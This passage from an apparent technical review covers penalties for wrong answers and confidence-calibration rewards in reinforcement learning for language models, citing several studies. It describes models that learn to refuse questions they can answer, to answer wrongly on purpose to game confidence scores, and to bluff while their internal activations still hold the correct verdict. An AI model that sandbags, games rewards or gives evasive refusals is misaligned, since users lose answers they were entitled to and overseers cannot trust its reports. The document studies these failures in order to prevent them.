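The check lowers every model's score on ordinary accuracy, even though it cuts Gemini's errors from 28% of questions to 9%. When the rule is stated, the check helps in every case. The middle column is weaker evidence than the last one because the two test different procedures. When the instructions told the model never to abstain, the check picked the better of the two answers instead.

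Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than they would have done by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

### Training with a penalty

The same penalty can be added to the training reward. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) call this Reinforced Hesitation in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with six different penalties. The models had to solve logic puzzles by working out which of five to seven islanders always tell the truth and which always lie. About two thirds of the puzzles were easy.

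| Penalty L | Threshold | Wrong answers | Abstentions, easy puzzles | Abstentions, hard puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | About 15% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1, 2 and 5 | 50–83% | Under 2% | 5–10% | 60–95% |
| 10 | 91% | Under 1% | About 10% | Over 95% |
| 20 | 95% | Almost none | All | All |

The exact percentages are uncertain. According to one figure caption, abstention was near zero for every penalty up to 5, but elsewhere the paper reports that the L = 1 model abstained on 19.5% of held-out puzzles. The 19.5% result fits the table better.

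At L = 10, abstentions on easy puzzles rose sharply to 97% around training step 80, then fell to about 10% by step 300. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret this as the model learning when to abstain. At L = 20, the model stopped answering altogether.

They repeated the experiment on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems, with the larger Qwen3.5-4B and penalties up to 10. Each model answered 2,538 problems 16 times.

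| Penalty L | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

Going from no penalty to L = 1 removed about six errors for every correct answer lost. Going from L = 5 to L = 10 lost nearly eight correct answers for every error avoided, which is worthwhile only if an error is at least about eight times as bad as a correct answer is good.

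The checker's mistakes also matter more as the penalty grows. Between 10% and 21% of the MATH answers that counted as wrong differed from the reference only in notation, though these were at most about 1% of all answers. If a checker rejects 5% of correct answers, even a model that is always right gets credit only 95% of the time. At L = 20, where the threshold is 95.2%, that model scores best by never answering. A designer should therefore read a sample of the rejected answers before raising the penalty.

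### Penalty or stated confidence?

A designer could instead train one model to state its confidence and have a program replace every answer with confidence below L/(1 + L) with "I don't know". If the stated confidence is accurate, this gives the same decisions as training with the penalty, and the same model works for every value of L.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained such a model on MATH and compared it with their five specialists. The score here is the percentage of correct answers minus L times the percentage of wrong ones.

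| Penalty L | Stated confidence: correct / wrong | Specialist: correct / wrong | Specialist's lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7% / 11.3% | 88.5% / 11.4% | −0.3 |
| 1 | 87.3% / 7.4% | 87.6% / 6.3% | +1.5 |
| 2 | 80.9% / 5.8% | 85.8% / 6.1% | +4.4 |
| 5 | 80.9% / 5.8% | 81.8% / 5.2% | +4.0 |
| 10 | 42.7% / 2.6% | 62.9% / 2.8% | +18.6 |

The specialists' large lead at L = 10 doesn't show that stated confidence is a poor approach in general. The confidence model behaved almost identically at thresholds of 67% and 83%, so it must rarely have stated a figure between them. The highest threshold, 91%, discarded many correct answers because the model had stated a lower confidence in them. Adjusting the stated figures on separate data might recover some of them. The comparison also favours the specialists because Mohamadi and colleagues selected each one by its score at its own penalty,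 on the same problems used for the comparison.

### When the model stops answering

Chow's rule determines when a model should abstain on a single question, but it doesn't explain why the L = 20 model also abstained on the easy puzzles. A smaller experiment by Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gives a clue. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, they fixed the score for an error at −1 and varied the score for abstaining. They used multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams and two small models, Granite (2 billion parameters) and Qwen (4 billion).

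| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Before training, Granite answered 47% of the questions correctly and Qwen 68%. Granite's abstentions jumped from 7% to 78% once the threshold passed its average accuracy, while Qwen's average was slightly above the highest threshold. The test set had only about 100 questions, but that jump is too large to be noise.

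Refusing everything would be optimal for a model that couldn't predict which questions it would get right. Granite seems to have had some ability to predict this. At a threshold of 50%, it answered about 21 questions and got about 15 (71%) right, so those questions would have been worth answering at a threshold of 65% too.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, explain why the average matters. All three of these studies trained with versions of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to the same question, compares each reward with the group's average, and makes the above-average answers more likely. Adding L to every reward leaves those comparisons unchanged, so we can say that abstaining pays L for certain, a correct answer pays 1 + L, and a wrong answer pays nothing. In a group of eight with k abstentions, the abstentions are on average above the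 group's mean by

((8 − k)/8) × [L − p(1 + L)].

The bracket is positive when p is below L/(1 + L), so every group that contains both abstentions and attempts favours abstaining below that threshold and answering above it, as Chow's rule requires.

The same network answers every question, so making "I don't know" more likely on a hard question also makes it more likely on an easy one. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this effect in models that judged logic problems or computer programs. An update on one class of items shifted the verdict on the other class about as much as an update on that other class did.

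Suppose half the questions are easy, with p = 1, and half are hard, with p = 0.4, and L = 9. Compared with abstaining, answering scores 1 point more on an easy question and 5 points less on a hard one (0.4 − 9 × 0.6 = −5). The best policy is therefore to answer only the easy half. But if every update moves both halves equally, the average push is 2 points towards abstaining, even on the questions the model always gets right. To reach the best policy, the model has to learn to treat the two halves differently before it stops attempting answers. Once every sample in a group is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal and nothing in that group pushes the model back towards answering.

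This suggests that training is likely to go wrong if L/(1 + L) is above the model's average accuracy at the start. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school maths problems, with a small model that began at 70% accuracy. The critical penalty for that model is 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3.

| Penalty L | Threshold | Problems answered after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 99% and 97% (two runs) |
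| 1.9 | 65% | 97% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 94% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 1% or less (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model refused to answer even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. These refusals are evasive hedges, since the model had good reason to expect a correct answer. Mohamadi and colleagues saw something similar on their logic puzzles. The model solved one puzzle every time with no penalty, but answered "I don't know" in 72% of attempts at L = 10.

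### A race between skill and caution

In the run at L = 2.9, the model kept answering even though its accuracy started at 70%, below the 75% threshold. Its accuracy on the problems it attempted passed 75% within 40 steps. Most of that gain probably came from better maths rather than from skipping hard problems, because accuracy also rose from 71% to 79% in a run at L = 0.6, where the model hardly abstained. At L = 9.4, accuracy reached 77% to 80%, too far below the 90% threshold to keep the model answering.

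Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. While the model's success rate is below the threshold, its attempts become rarer, but the remaining ones teach it to solve more problems. The model recovers if its success rate passes the threshold while attempts are still common, but if attempts run out first, it keeps answering "I don't know."

Testing the idea required a version of training in which attempts got the same reward at the start but improvement brought no extra reward. The test used Datalog problems, which ask whether a goal follows from a set of facts and rules. If the goal doesn't follow, the model can say so and list everything that does, which a checker can verify. It can instead claim that the goal follows, which gets a fixed reward even without a valid proof. This bluff replaces abstention as the safe report, but the arithmetic is the same. The bluff gets a certain reward of b, while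 an attempt gets r with probability p, so the two have the same expected reward when pr/b = 1.

In the control runs, a lottery replaced the checker and rewarded attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate. With pr/b at 0.95, all four runs with the checker first shifted towards bluffing, and their share of honest verdicts fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering to between 68% and 85%. In all four lottery runs, the share ended at 1% or less. With pr/b at 0.80, no run recovered, even with the checker.

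The result held up in a harder test, which used problems with longer proofs and a ratio of 0.92. Bottman and Oblomkov recorded their predictions in advance: each checked run had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering, and every lottery run would collapse. The three checked runs recovered only partly, ending at 20% to 47% honest, and all three lottery runs ended near zero.

The race would explain both odd results on the islander puzzles, the temporary spike at L = 10 and the permanent silence at L = 20. Nobody has run the lottery control on those puzzles, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

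### Raising the penalty in stages

If a model stops answering because it isn't yet good enough, the obvious remedy is to let it improve first. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend giving a large reward for checked attempts at first and lowering it once the model's current success rate satisfies pr/b > 1 at the lower reward. For abstention, this would mean starting with a small L and raising it only after accuracy on attempted questions exceeds L/(1 + L) for the new L.

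They tested the schedule on the harder Datalog problems. A first phase that rewarded only verified proofs and refutations raised the success rate from 66% to 77%. They then switched to the reward for "I don't know" at which the original model had a ratio of 0.92. In three runs, the improved model never fell below 67% honest and ended at 78% to 82%. With the same reward, the original model had fallen to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering.

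The gain was smaller on the easier problems, where the schedule prevented the slide towards bluffing but runs without the schedule had recovered anyway. When the generous phase used the lottery, the model fell to 29% honest after the cut before ending at 83%, and success rates didn't rise, so the checking matters as well as the generosity.

This is good evidence for one synthetic task. The tests used one pre-trained model for each problem type, and none involved "I don't know". For abstention, I would try the schedule first, mainly because it requires little beyond measuring accuracy during training.

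Rewarding attempts too much also causes errors. In another experiment, two models judged whether programs were correct and were rewarded for any bug they could demonstrate. When the expected reward for reporting a bug in a faulty program was three times the reward for saying "correct", both models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy. Rewarding answers too much could similarly teach a model to answer questions that have no answer.

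Training software can also change the effective penalty when it processes rewards. Many versions of GRPO divide each group's scores by their standard deviation. In a group with seven abstentions and one attempt, the attempt then gets a score of the same size whatever L is, positive if correct and negative if wrong. Bottman and Oblomkov cite Che and colleagues' result that this moves the threshold to 50% when few samples answer. A designer who sets L = 9 to get a threshold of 90% should turn the division off, as Bottman and Oblomkov did.

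Sometimes a model abstains too rarely at first for the reward to have any effect. When Jha and colleagues trained Granite on MATH, the model said "I don't know" in 0.03% of cases before training and 0% after. They then taught it to abstain before reinforcement learning, using examples in which 30% of the answers, chosen at random, read "I don't know". Because the choice was random, the examples taught the model to say the phrase but not when to use it. After reinforcement learning, this model abstained on 39% of problems. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, its share of correct answers was 31 percentage points lower, and its share of wrong answers was only 8 points lower.

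### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that always gives the safe report may no longer distinguish the cases, or it may still represent the difference but have stopped reporting it. Bottman and Oblomkov tested which was true on the easier Datalog problems with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. They fitted the probe before reinforcement learning to predict whether a goal follows, then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models.

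These models claimed that almost every goal followed. Training had raised the probe's scores for goals that didn't follow, so at its original cutoff the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of them. But when a goal that followed and one that didn't were picked at random, the probe still scored the one that followed higher 92% to 99% of the time.

The models were bluffing, in the sense used here, rather than making honest mistakes, because they still contained information that contradicted their answers. That makes retraining more promising than if the knowledge were gone, though the model still has to produce some honest attempts for a reward to reinforce. Whether the same holds for a model that has collapsed into "I don't know" is untested. The GSM8K results only show that, before training, such a model could solve many of the problems it later refused.

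### One penalty for many users

One objection to any fixed penalty is that users differ. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. A student who wants ideas might prefer a guess that is 30% likely to be right, while a nurse checking a dose might want the model to say "I don't know" unless its answer is at least 99% likely to be right. Whatever L the designer chooses, the model will be too cautious for the student or too bold for the nurse.

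Kalai and colleagues propose stating the stakes in the prompt. A model could then guess when the penalty for a wrong answer is small and say "I don't know" when it is large, as students do in exams with different marking rules. This works only if models respond to stated stakes, and the two studies that tested this seem at first to disagree.

| | Mohamadi and colleagues | Kalai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
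| Models | 11, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Penalties stated | 1, 5, 25, 100 | 0, 1, 3, 9 |
| Questions | School maths, medical exams, graduate-level science | Short factual questions |
| Effect on abstention | None on medical exams, almost none on school maths, some on science | All four models abstained more as the penalty rose |

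On the medical exams, Mohamadi and colleagues found that no model abstained at any penalty, although 6% to 36% of answers were wrong. Even with 6% wrong, a penalty of 25 gives an average score of about −0.6. On the much harder science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% with no stated penalty to 21% at a penalty of 100.

Kalai and colleagues tested newer models and asked hard questions, with accuracy between 37% and 71%. Either may explain part of the difference. If difficulty matters, models may respond to the stakes mainly when they have obvious reason for doubt. Both studies found that the models responded too little. At high penalties, they would often have scored better by refusing every question.

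A transcript from Mohamadi and colleagues shows that a model can reason correctly about the stakes and then fail to follow its conclusion. DeepSeek-V3 was given a word problem about two salaries, with a penalty of 5. Its reasoning described the question as ambiguous, identified abstaining as the safest choice, and included "I don't know" in the required format. It then turned to what the answer would be if a choice were forced, and the model gave a wrong number as its final answer.

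Mohamadi and colleagues tried training a model on stated penalties using MATH. For each question, they drew L at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated it in the prompt. The model abstained more at higher penalties, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate specialists. A model trained at the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better.

One possible reason is that a model that ignores the stated penalty gets the same expected reward as if every question carried the average penalty. Training can therefore make most of its early progress by finding a single compromise level of caution, and must then also learn to adjust that level to the stated penalty. The optimal policy does use the stated penalty, so a different training method may still find it.

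Until one does, a company with one well-defined use, such as answering questions about drug doses, can train a specialist with a suitable penalty. It could also keep several specialists and ask the most cautious one first, passing the question on whenever a model abstains. On MATH, a chain of all five reached 90.0% correct with an average of 1.6 queries per problem, but 10.0% of its final answers were wrong, almost as many as with no penalty. Without the L = 0 model, the chain got 88.5% correct and 6.9% wrong. The L = 1 specialist does about as well alone, so the chain adds little for a user who wants few errors.

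Stating the rule in an evaluation is worthwhile even if models respond poorly, because a bad score then reflects the model's failure to follow a rule it was given. The rule is less convincing as a description of ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely put a confidence threshold in their questions. Many users couldn't name one, and someone with several uses for an answer may have several thresholds. An answer with a reliable probability, such as "1920, 60% likely", would work for all of them, just as an honest storm forecast is useful to residents with different thresholds for leaving.

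## Rewarding an answer and its confidence together

To train a model to give answers such as "1920, 60% likely", a designer has to score both the year and the percentage. Proper scores make an honest probability optimal, but they assume that the forecaster can't influence the event. Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't affect whether a storm hits, a language model chooses an answer and then states the chance that it is right. The model can make that chance easy to state correctly by choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong.

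### Why giving up can score best

Suppose the model's best answer has probability p of being right and the model states p honestly. The Brier score, written as a reward, is minus the squared error of the stated probability, so the average reward is −p(1 − p), or −0.24 for "1920, 60%". If the model writes "Unknown, 0%" instead, the checker marks the answer wrong, which matches the stated 0%, so the reward is 0, the highest available. The 0% is honest, but the answer is an evasive hedge because the model had a date with a 60% chance of being right.

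Adding a correctness reward changes the average to p − p(1 − p) = p². Giving up still earns 0, so any answer with a chance of being correct earns more on average, and the average reward rises with that chance.

The balance between the two parts matters because doubling the Brier penalty makes the average reward p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below one half. The logarithmic score has a similar problem, since on its own it averages p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is negative unless p is 0 or 1.

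| Reward | Average at p = 0.3 | Average at p = 0.6 | When giving up (0) pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier alone | −0.21 | −0.24 | Always, short of certainty |
| Correctness + Brier | 0.09 | 0.36 | Never |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | −0.12 | 0.12 | Below 50% |
| Logarithmic alone | −0.61 | −0.67 | Always, short of certainty |
| Correctness + logarithmic | −0.31 | −0.07 | Below about 65% |

The doubled penalty can even discourage learning. A model that gets a question right 10% of the time receives an average reward of −0.08, but at 20% the average is −0.12, so improving lowers its reward.

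### Correctness plus Brier

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models with the reward in the second row of the table. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward is

y − (c − y)².

They prove that, for any answer the model might give, expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals that answer's probability of being right. They also prove that among answers stated with honest confidence, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward, so the committed honest answer is optimal. The same holds for other proper scores with a bounded penalty, if the correctness reward is large enough.

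The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model, on maths problems and on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from the HotpotQA questions so that some were much harder than others. Calibration error in the table is calculated the usual way, by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

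| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Maths accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point and removed most of the calibration error. But a model that reported 62% confidence in every HotpotQA answer would also have a calibration error near zero. Its Brier score would be 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24, compared with 0.37 for the model trained on correctness and 0.21 for RLCR. Most of the gain in Brier score could therefore have come from lowering every confidence by the same amount. RLCR also somewhat improved how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When a right and a wrong HotpotQA answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence 69% of the time,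 compared with 50%, or chance, after training on correctness.

The benefit carried over to other subjects, though less strongly. On six datasets that the HotpotQA models had not trained on, calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training on correctness and 0.21 after RLCR. Damani and colleagues call the remaining error high. They also asked the model the same question several times and added up its confidence in each different answer. On unfamiliar datasets the total often exceeded 100%, so the model must have been confident in answers that contradict each other.

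RLCR models write a short analysis of their own uncertainty before stating a confidence, but this analysis seems to account for only a small part of their better calibration. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its answers shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the ordinary model to write such an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

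### A test for rewards that pay for giving up

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (July 2026), Tan, Lin and colleagues worked out which rewards avoid "confidence reward hacking". This is their term for a model answering wrongly on purpose, or abstaining, because its confidence then scores better.

Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The reward is safe if and only if it meets three conditions:

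1. f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c are equal at every c. Call their common value h(c).
2. h(c) is never positive.
3. At the lowest confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

Under conditions 1 and 2, a model maximizes its average reward by reporting its true probability of success. A model that succeeds with probability p and states confidence c earns p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c) on average. By condition 1, the slope of this expression in c is (c − p)h(c). Since h is never positive, the average reward can't fall as c rises towards p and can't rise as c increases beyond p. If h is always negative, p is the only optimal report.

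Condition 3 ensures that a model can't gain by deliberately answering badly. A model that can answer correctly with probability p can also reach any lower probability by writing nonsense some of the time. The expected reward for reporting confidence honestly must therefore never fall as p rises. Its slope is f(p) − g(p), so a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one at every confidence. Under the other conditions, f never falls and g never rises with confidence, so it is enough to compare them at the lowest confidence.

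Designers can use this as a quick check. Under correctness plus Brier, a right answer stated at 0% confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong one, so the reward just passes. If the Brier penalty is doubled, the right answer earns −1 while the wrong one still earns 0, so the reward fails. The logarithmic score fails at any weight, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. It passes if its weight is reduced to about 0.19 and the model is barred from stating a confidence below 1/203.

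### Averaging over abstention thresholds

Safe rewards are also closely related to the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed. With a confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). Imagine that the model states its confidence c once, and a program then answers on its behalf for every threshold below c and abstains for every threshold above it. If the designer gives threshold t the weight w(t) and adds up the results, the rewards are

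f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt,  g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) t/(1 − t) dt.

Tan and colleagues proved that every such average is safe, building on work by two other groups that had trained or evaluated models this way. At a single threshold, an honest model earns (p − t)/(1 − t) on average if p is above t, and 0 otherwise. This is never negative and never falls as p rises, so the same is true of the weighted total. They also proved the converse, that every safe reward is an average of this kind plus one constant for right answers or another for wrong answers, where the constant for right answers is at least as large.

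The weights w(t) = 2(1 − t) give f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c², which is exactly the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains a model for many users at once, from the student who wants any plausible guess to the nurse who needs near certainty. The student counts for more, because a threshold of 10% has nine times the weight of a threshold of 90%. Equal weights give f(c) = c and g(c) = c + log(1 − c), which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid reward.

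### Models that learned to give up

Tan and colleagues then trained three small models with safe and unsafe rewards. When they trained Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters) with the Brier or logarithmic score alone, its accuracy fell to 0.03% or less on every dataset they tried. Adding a correctness reward with the wrong balance had less uniform effects. This table gives Qwen 2.5's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed.

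| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled Brier penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as expected if it gives up where its chance of success is below 50%. The logarithmic version, which has a higher break-even point, led to larger losses at every difficulty level. Towards the end of training, some replies were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

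Other datasets show that an unsafe reward doesn't always do visible harm. On DeepMath, a collection of difficult maths problems, both unsafe mixtures cut accuracy to almost zero, compared with 39% to 53% under the correctness reward. On BigMath, the doubled Brier penalty made hardly any difference, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time.

Tan and colleagues do not establish the reason. One possible explanation is the spillover between questions that Bottman and Oblomkov measured. If it applies here, the outcome may depend on whether the typical question is above or below the break-even point. BigMath's easy problems, which the model solved 95% of the time, would then have protected the hard ones. This explanation fits the four datasets, but nobody has tested it.

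Developers can easily miss that a model is giving up on hard questions during training, because its overall accuracy can still rise as it improves on easy ones. Those who train on confidence should therefore track accuracy separately for each level of difficulty and count replies such as "Unknown".

### From overconfident to underconfident

All safe rewards with h(c) below zero have the same best report, but trained models don't match it exactly, and the weights on the thresholds affect whether they report too high or too low. If a model's success rate is 60%, stating 80% leads to wrong decisions for users with thresholds between 60% and 80%, and stating 40% does so for users with thresholds between 40% and 60%. A reward with most of its weight on low thresholds penalizes understatement more than overstatement, so the model will tend towards overconfidence. Extra weight on high thresholds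 makes it tend towards underconfidence.

Tan and colleagues arranged eight rewards on a scale, from correctness alone at the overconfident end to the Brier-log hybrid at the underconfident end. RLCR is in the middle, where stating 80% or 40% when the true chance of being correct is 60% lowers the average reward by the same 0.04. Under the hybrid, stating 80% lowers it by 0.077 and stating 40% lowers it by 0.038. Across models and datasets, the trained models became less overconfident from the first end of the scale to the other, except for one model on DeepMath that often failed to follow the answer format.

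Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a reward preserves accuracy. The hybrid passes, but Qwen 2.5 solved only 33% of the easy DeepMath problems with it, compared with 53% under correctness alone and 51% under correctness plus Brier. A weaker incentive to improve may partly explain the gap. The model's gain from improving is the slope f(p) − g(p), which at a success rate of 40% is 1 for correctness alone, 0.8 for correctness plus Brier and 0.51 for the hybrid.

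The slope also becomes very small on questions that the model almost always gets wrong. Raising the success rate from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the average reward under a correctness reward, but only 0.0075 under RLCR. If RLCR slows learning on hard problems, the designer can double the correctness part and leave the Brier part unchanged. The average reward then becomes p + p², which passes the test, and the same improvement adds 0.0575.

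### Scoring the confidence after the answer

Another way to stop a model from choosing wrong answers is to train only its stated confidence. The model writes its answer as usual, then gives its confidence as a percentage, and the score applies only to that percentage.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, did this with a Brier score for written percentages. After each answer, the model assigns a probability qᵢ to writing each whole number i from 0 to 100. With y for correctness again, the loss is

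sum over i of qᵢ (y − i/100)².

Averaged over right and wrong answers, each squared error equals (i/100 − p)² plus a constant. The loss is therefore lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage nearest to p. If its answers to questions like this one are right two times in three, it should always write 67%. Nobody has to work out the right percentage beforehand, because the right and wrong answers supply it.

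Training on 2,000 questions took four minutes on four graphics processors. On HotpotQA, the calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.48 to 0.04. It also fell on four other datasets, though by less. Ministral-8B's error fell from 0.68 to 0.10, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell only from 0.63 to 0.42, even though the loss and the theorem were the same. Li and colleagues mention data quality, model design and the course of training as possible obstacles.

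The trained model can also state confidence in another model's answers. Li and colleagues had a tuned Llama do this for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that they couldn't retrain. Over five datasets, the tuned Llama's average calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own confidence statements.

This loss gives a model no incentive to make its answers worse or better, so it suits a model whose answers are already good enough. Damani and colleagues tested a related design, in which a second large model learned to rate the answers of a model trained on correctness. On HotpotQA its calibration error was 0.07. On maths its error matched RLCR's 0.10, and it ranked right answers above wrong ones 78% of the time, compared with 67% for RLCR. RLCR was better calibrated on datasets outside its training, though, and it runs without a second model.

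### Correct minus stated probability

When a model chooses from a fixed list of options, it can output a probability for each one instead of writing a percentage. A correctness reward would push the probability of the most likely option towards 100%, as it does with "1920", but a small change to the reward prevents this.

*SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) has the model sample an option, then gives a reward of 1 if the option is correct or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave that option. Suppose the model puts 90% on 1920 and 10% on 1980, while its information supports 60% and 40%. When it samples 1920, the average reward is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. When it samples 1980, the average is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Training therefore moves probability from 1920 to 1980. At 60% and 40%, both average rewards are zero, so training no longer favors either option.

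The reward looks improvised, but it follows from the Brier score. Write pᵢ for the probability of option i, dᵢ for its correctness (1 or 0) and ∇ for the slope with respect to the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning of this type changes the parameters in the direction of the reward times ∇log pᵢ. Option i comes up with probability pᵢ, and pᵢ∇log pᵢ = ∇pᵢ, so the average change is

sum of pᵢ(dᵢ − pᵢ)∇log pᵢ = sum of (dᵢ − pᵢ)∇pᵢ = −½∇[sum of (pᵢ − dᵢ)²].

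The right-hand side is a gradient descent step on half the Brier score. Each sampled option gives a noisy estimate of that step, and the estimates average to the correct value.

The derivation works only if the software treats the reward as a fixed number. If it also differentiates the pᵢ inside the reward, the model maximises its average reward instead. With two options, the best report is then halfway between the model's belief and 50%, so a model with a belief of 80% does best by reporting 65%. This programming mistake makes a score meant to reward honest reports reward hedging.

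Gan and colleagues tested the reward on 10,027 multiple-choice decisions, after a short warm-up in which the model saw the correct options. The model was almost as accurate as one given ordinary supervised training (71.7% against 72.0%) and had lower calibration error (0.076 against 0.093), but it was worse at handling missing evidence. On questions that couldn't be answered from the text, it gave a firm answer 21.6% of the time, against 17.5% for the supervised model.

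### How one division causes overconfidence

A sound reward can still produce an overconfident model if the training software alters that reward. Standard GRPO, for example, divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that this division makes probability forecasts overconfident for events that depend on chance.

In one example, an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half the samples in a group state 70% while the other half state 80%. The reward is the logarithmic score.

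| Outcome | Probability | 80% minus 70%, raw reward | 80% minus 70%, after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.7 | +0.13 | +2 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.3 | −0.41 | −2 |
| Average | | −0.03 | +0.8 |

The raw rewards favour the honest 70%, because overstating the chance gains a little when the event happens and loses about three times as much when it doesn't. All the samples in a group face the same outcome, so the division rescales the small gains and the large losses to the same size. Only their frequency then matters, and an event with a 70% chance happens more often than not, so training favours the higher figure. The same happens at 90% or 95%. For events with a chance below 50%, training pushes the forecast towards zero.

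Bereket and Leskovec first tried this on artificial data with twenty categories of question, each with its own true probability. The model trained with standard GRPO stated 99% for every category above one half and 1% for every category below it. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 for the model trained without the division. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real laboratory experiments in which biologists had reduced the activity of one gene and measured the effect on the cell. On this task, the calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. The comparison is slightly harsh on standard GRPO, because they ran it as long as the other methods even though its score on validation data had begun to fall early.

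A developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the difference between the two versions. On the artificial data, both picked the more likely outcome 75% of the time, and on the gene data the figures were 67% and 68%. Two related algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation, PPO and RLOO, also gave well-calibrated forecasts.

Switching to the Brier score is unlikely to help. Bereket and Leskovec calculated how GRPO would rate different reports under that score and found the same bias towards overconfidence. The division may also affect training on ordinary questions with fixed answers. If every sample in a group gives the same answer, they are all right or all wrong, as in the table. Gan and colleagues left the division out for a similar reason, and Tan and colleagues didn't use it either. A second reason to turn it off is that it can move the threshold for abstaining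 to 50%.

### Several answers, each with a probability

The answer "1920, 60% likely" leaves out the probability the model assigns to alternatives such as 1980. A doctor who suspects appendicitis but can't rule out a kidney stone would want to hear about both. Sampling the model several times is a poor way to find the alternatives, because reinforcement learning for correctness tends to make it repeat its most probable answer.

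In March 2026, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained models to list several different answers in one reply, each with its own probability. For K answers, the reward is

number of right answers − average of (cᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where cᵢ is the confidence in answer i and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is right. An answer with probability p, honestly stated, adds p − p(1 − p)/K to the average reward. This rises with p, so the best list contains the K most likely answers. With K = 2, the best reply to the question about the strike is "1920, 60%; 1980, 40%", which is the model's whole belief. A reward that scores only the nearest of several guesses would have asked for the two dates without the percentages.

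They trained Qwen3-8B to list three answers on medical cases, programming tasks and HotpotQA questions, and compared its lists with three separate replies from a model trained with RLCR. The medical cases and programming tasks can have several right answers, while each HotpotQA question has one.

| | Medical diagnosis | HotpotQA, paragraphs removed | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers per three, separate replies | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
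| Right answers per three, one list | 0.77 | 0.27 | 1.38 |
| Tokens, separate replies | 1,378 | 1,782 | 518 |
| Tokens, one list | 510 | 622 | 251 |
| Accuracy of one answer, separate replies | 55% | 17% | 27% |
| Accuracy of the first answer in the list | 43% | 19% | 48% |

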